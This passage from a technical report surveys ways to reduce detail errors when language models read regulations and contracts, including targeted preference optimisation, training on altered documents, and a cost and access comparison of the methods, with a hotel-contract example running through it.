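In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained models to get the details of regulations right. They collected 172 real documents from China, the United States and the European Union, many about storing and transporting hydrogen, and added 150 synthetic ones. They defined five kinds of error. The table gives an example of each and the error rates for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training.

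| Kind of detail | Regulation | Wrong answer | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At most 70 MPa | At most 75 MPa | 30% | 9% |
| Unit | 70 MPa | 70 bar | 34% | 15% |
| Scope | Stationary storage | All storage systems | 24% | 8% |
| Level of obligation | Operators shall hold a certificate | Operators should hold one | 27% | 10% |
| Condition | Certificate needed above 50 MPa | Certificate always needed | 26% | 10% |

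The chatbot's answer to the hotel manager contains two of these errors. It changes a threshold from 7 days to 30 and a scope from the customer to either party.

The training used direct preference optimisation, in which a model sees a good and a bad answer to the same question and learns to prefer the good one. For each pair, it tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log (P(good) ÷ P₀(good)) − log (P(bad) ÷ P₀(bad))])

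P is the probability the model being trained gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how sensitive the loss is to the difference. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one.

Liu and colleagues made each bad answer by changing a single detail of the good one, such as raising or lowering a threshold by 10% to 20%. Because the two answers are otherwise identical, the training signal concentrates on that detail. They measured the signal as 3.8 times as strong on the changed detail as on other words, compared with 1.1 times for ordinary pairs, whose answers differ in many ways. Training on these pairs cut the overall error rate from 28% to 11%, while training on ordinary pairs cut it to 15%.

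The study also has the best evidence on long documents. Training cut the error rate from 22% to 8% for inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and from 36% to 15% for inputs of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The figures for the longer inputs are less certain because that group had only 266 test questions and its inputs exceeded the 32,000-token window that the paper lists for this model. The trained model also made fewer errors on financial filings (15% instead of 26%) and medical guidelines (14% instead of 24%) without further training.

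The study did not test whether the wrong details were typical of such regulations, and the error in its main example has a different cause. When asked about a facility running at 75 MPa, the untrained model copied that figure from the question and reported it as the limit, although the standard set the limit at 70 MPa. Training against all kinds of errors may still reduce template overrides, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

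Preference training on contracts could target these errors directly by using the default as the rejected answer. For the hotel's clause, the model would learn to prefer "7 days" to "30 days". The training set would also need standard agreements, where "30 days" is the preferred answer. Otherwise the model might learn to avoid "30 days" altogether and make mistakes on most contracts.

### Training on altered documents

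Another method trains the model on counterfactual documents, edited to change the answer, so the model can be right only by following the text. Unlike removing template sentences from radiology reports, this leaves the genre's conventions in the training data.

*COFFEQA* (2026) has a language model make the edits, with instructions to replace the original answer wherever it occurs, adjust any grammar that depends on it, and leave everything else unchanged. Such small edits can leave clues to the old answer, which make test results harder to interpret but might be useful in training. For example, a model trained on agreements that let only the customer terminate, but still contain the phrase "if either party terminates", would learn to follow the termination clause despite the leftover phrase.

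*Understanding QA generation* (2026) trained Bangla models on both original and altered passages. One model's answers from the passage scored 0.86 for similarity to the correct answer on original passages and 0.87 on altered ones, so it followed both about equally well. It was much worse at reporting its own knowledge when the passage had been altered, scoring 0.23. This might matter little in a contract assistant, unless the manager also wants to know what is usual in the trade. The model could then describe the hotel's unusual clause as normal.

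### Access, cost and side effects

The methods differ in which of the model's internals a developer needs to access, and in how they have been shown to affect answers about documents that follow the standard.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Effect where text and prior agree | Longest text tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off heads | Internal activations | Finding the heads | Small gain on ordinary questions; other abilities untested | Retrieved passages |
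| Fixed correction | Scores for all possible next words | A second calculation for every word | Often large losses | News articles |
| Adaptive correction | The same, and sometimes attention | A second calculation and a conflict check | Usually smaller losses, some large | Retrieved passages |
| Activation steering | Internal activations | Building the vector | Unmeasured by Bae and colleagues | Short prompts |
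| Training on details | The model's parameters | Expert labels and computing time | Not reported separately | 64,000 tokens |
| Training on altered documents | The model's parameters | Making the documents and training | Equally good on original and altered passages in Bangla | Short passages |

Context-aware decoding needs no training, and its second calculation leaves out the document, so it should add relatively little work for a 40-page agreement. JuICE processes the whole agreement twice. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.50 seconds per question for the fixed correction and, among the adaptive methods, 0.52 for AdaCAD, 0.96 for DCRD and 2.4 for COIECD. Training takes far more computation at the start but adds none when the model answers. Liu and colleagues used four processors for about 18 hours to train the 7-billion-parameter model, and eight for about 72 hours to train one ten times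 as large.

The hotel's manager cannot use any of these methods through an ordinary chatbot. A closed interface returns only text, which rules out switching off attention heads, steering, and any correction that needs the scores for all possible words. Training is possible only if the provider offers it as a service. A developer could still use the text search from *Accept or Repair* and have the software prompt the model for the clause if the answer's key words do not appear in the agreement.
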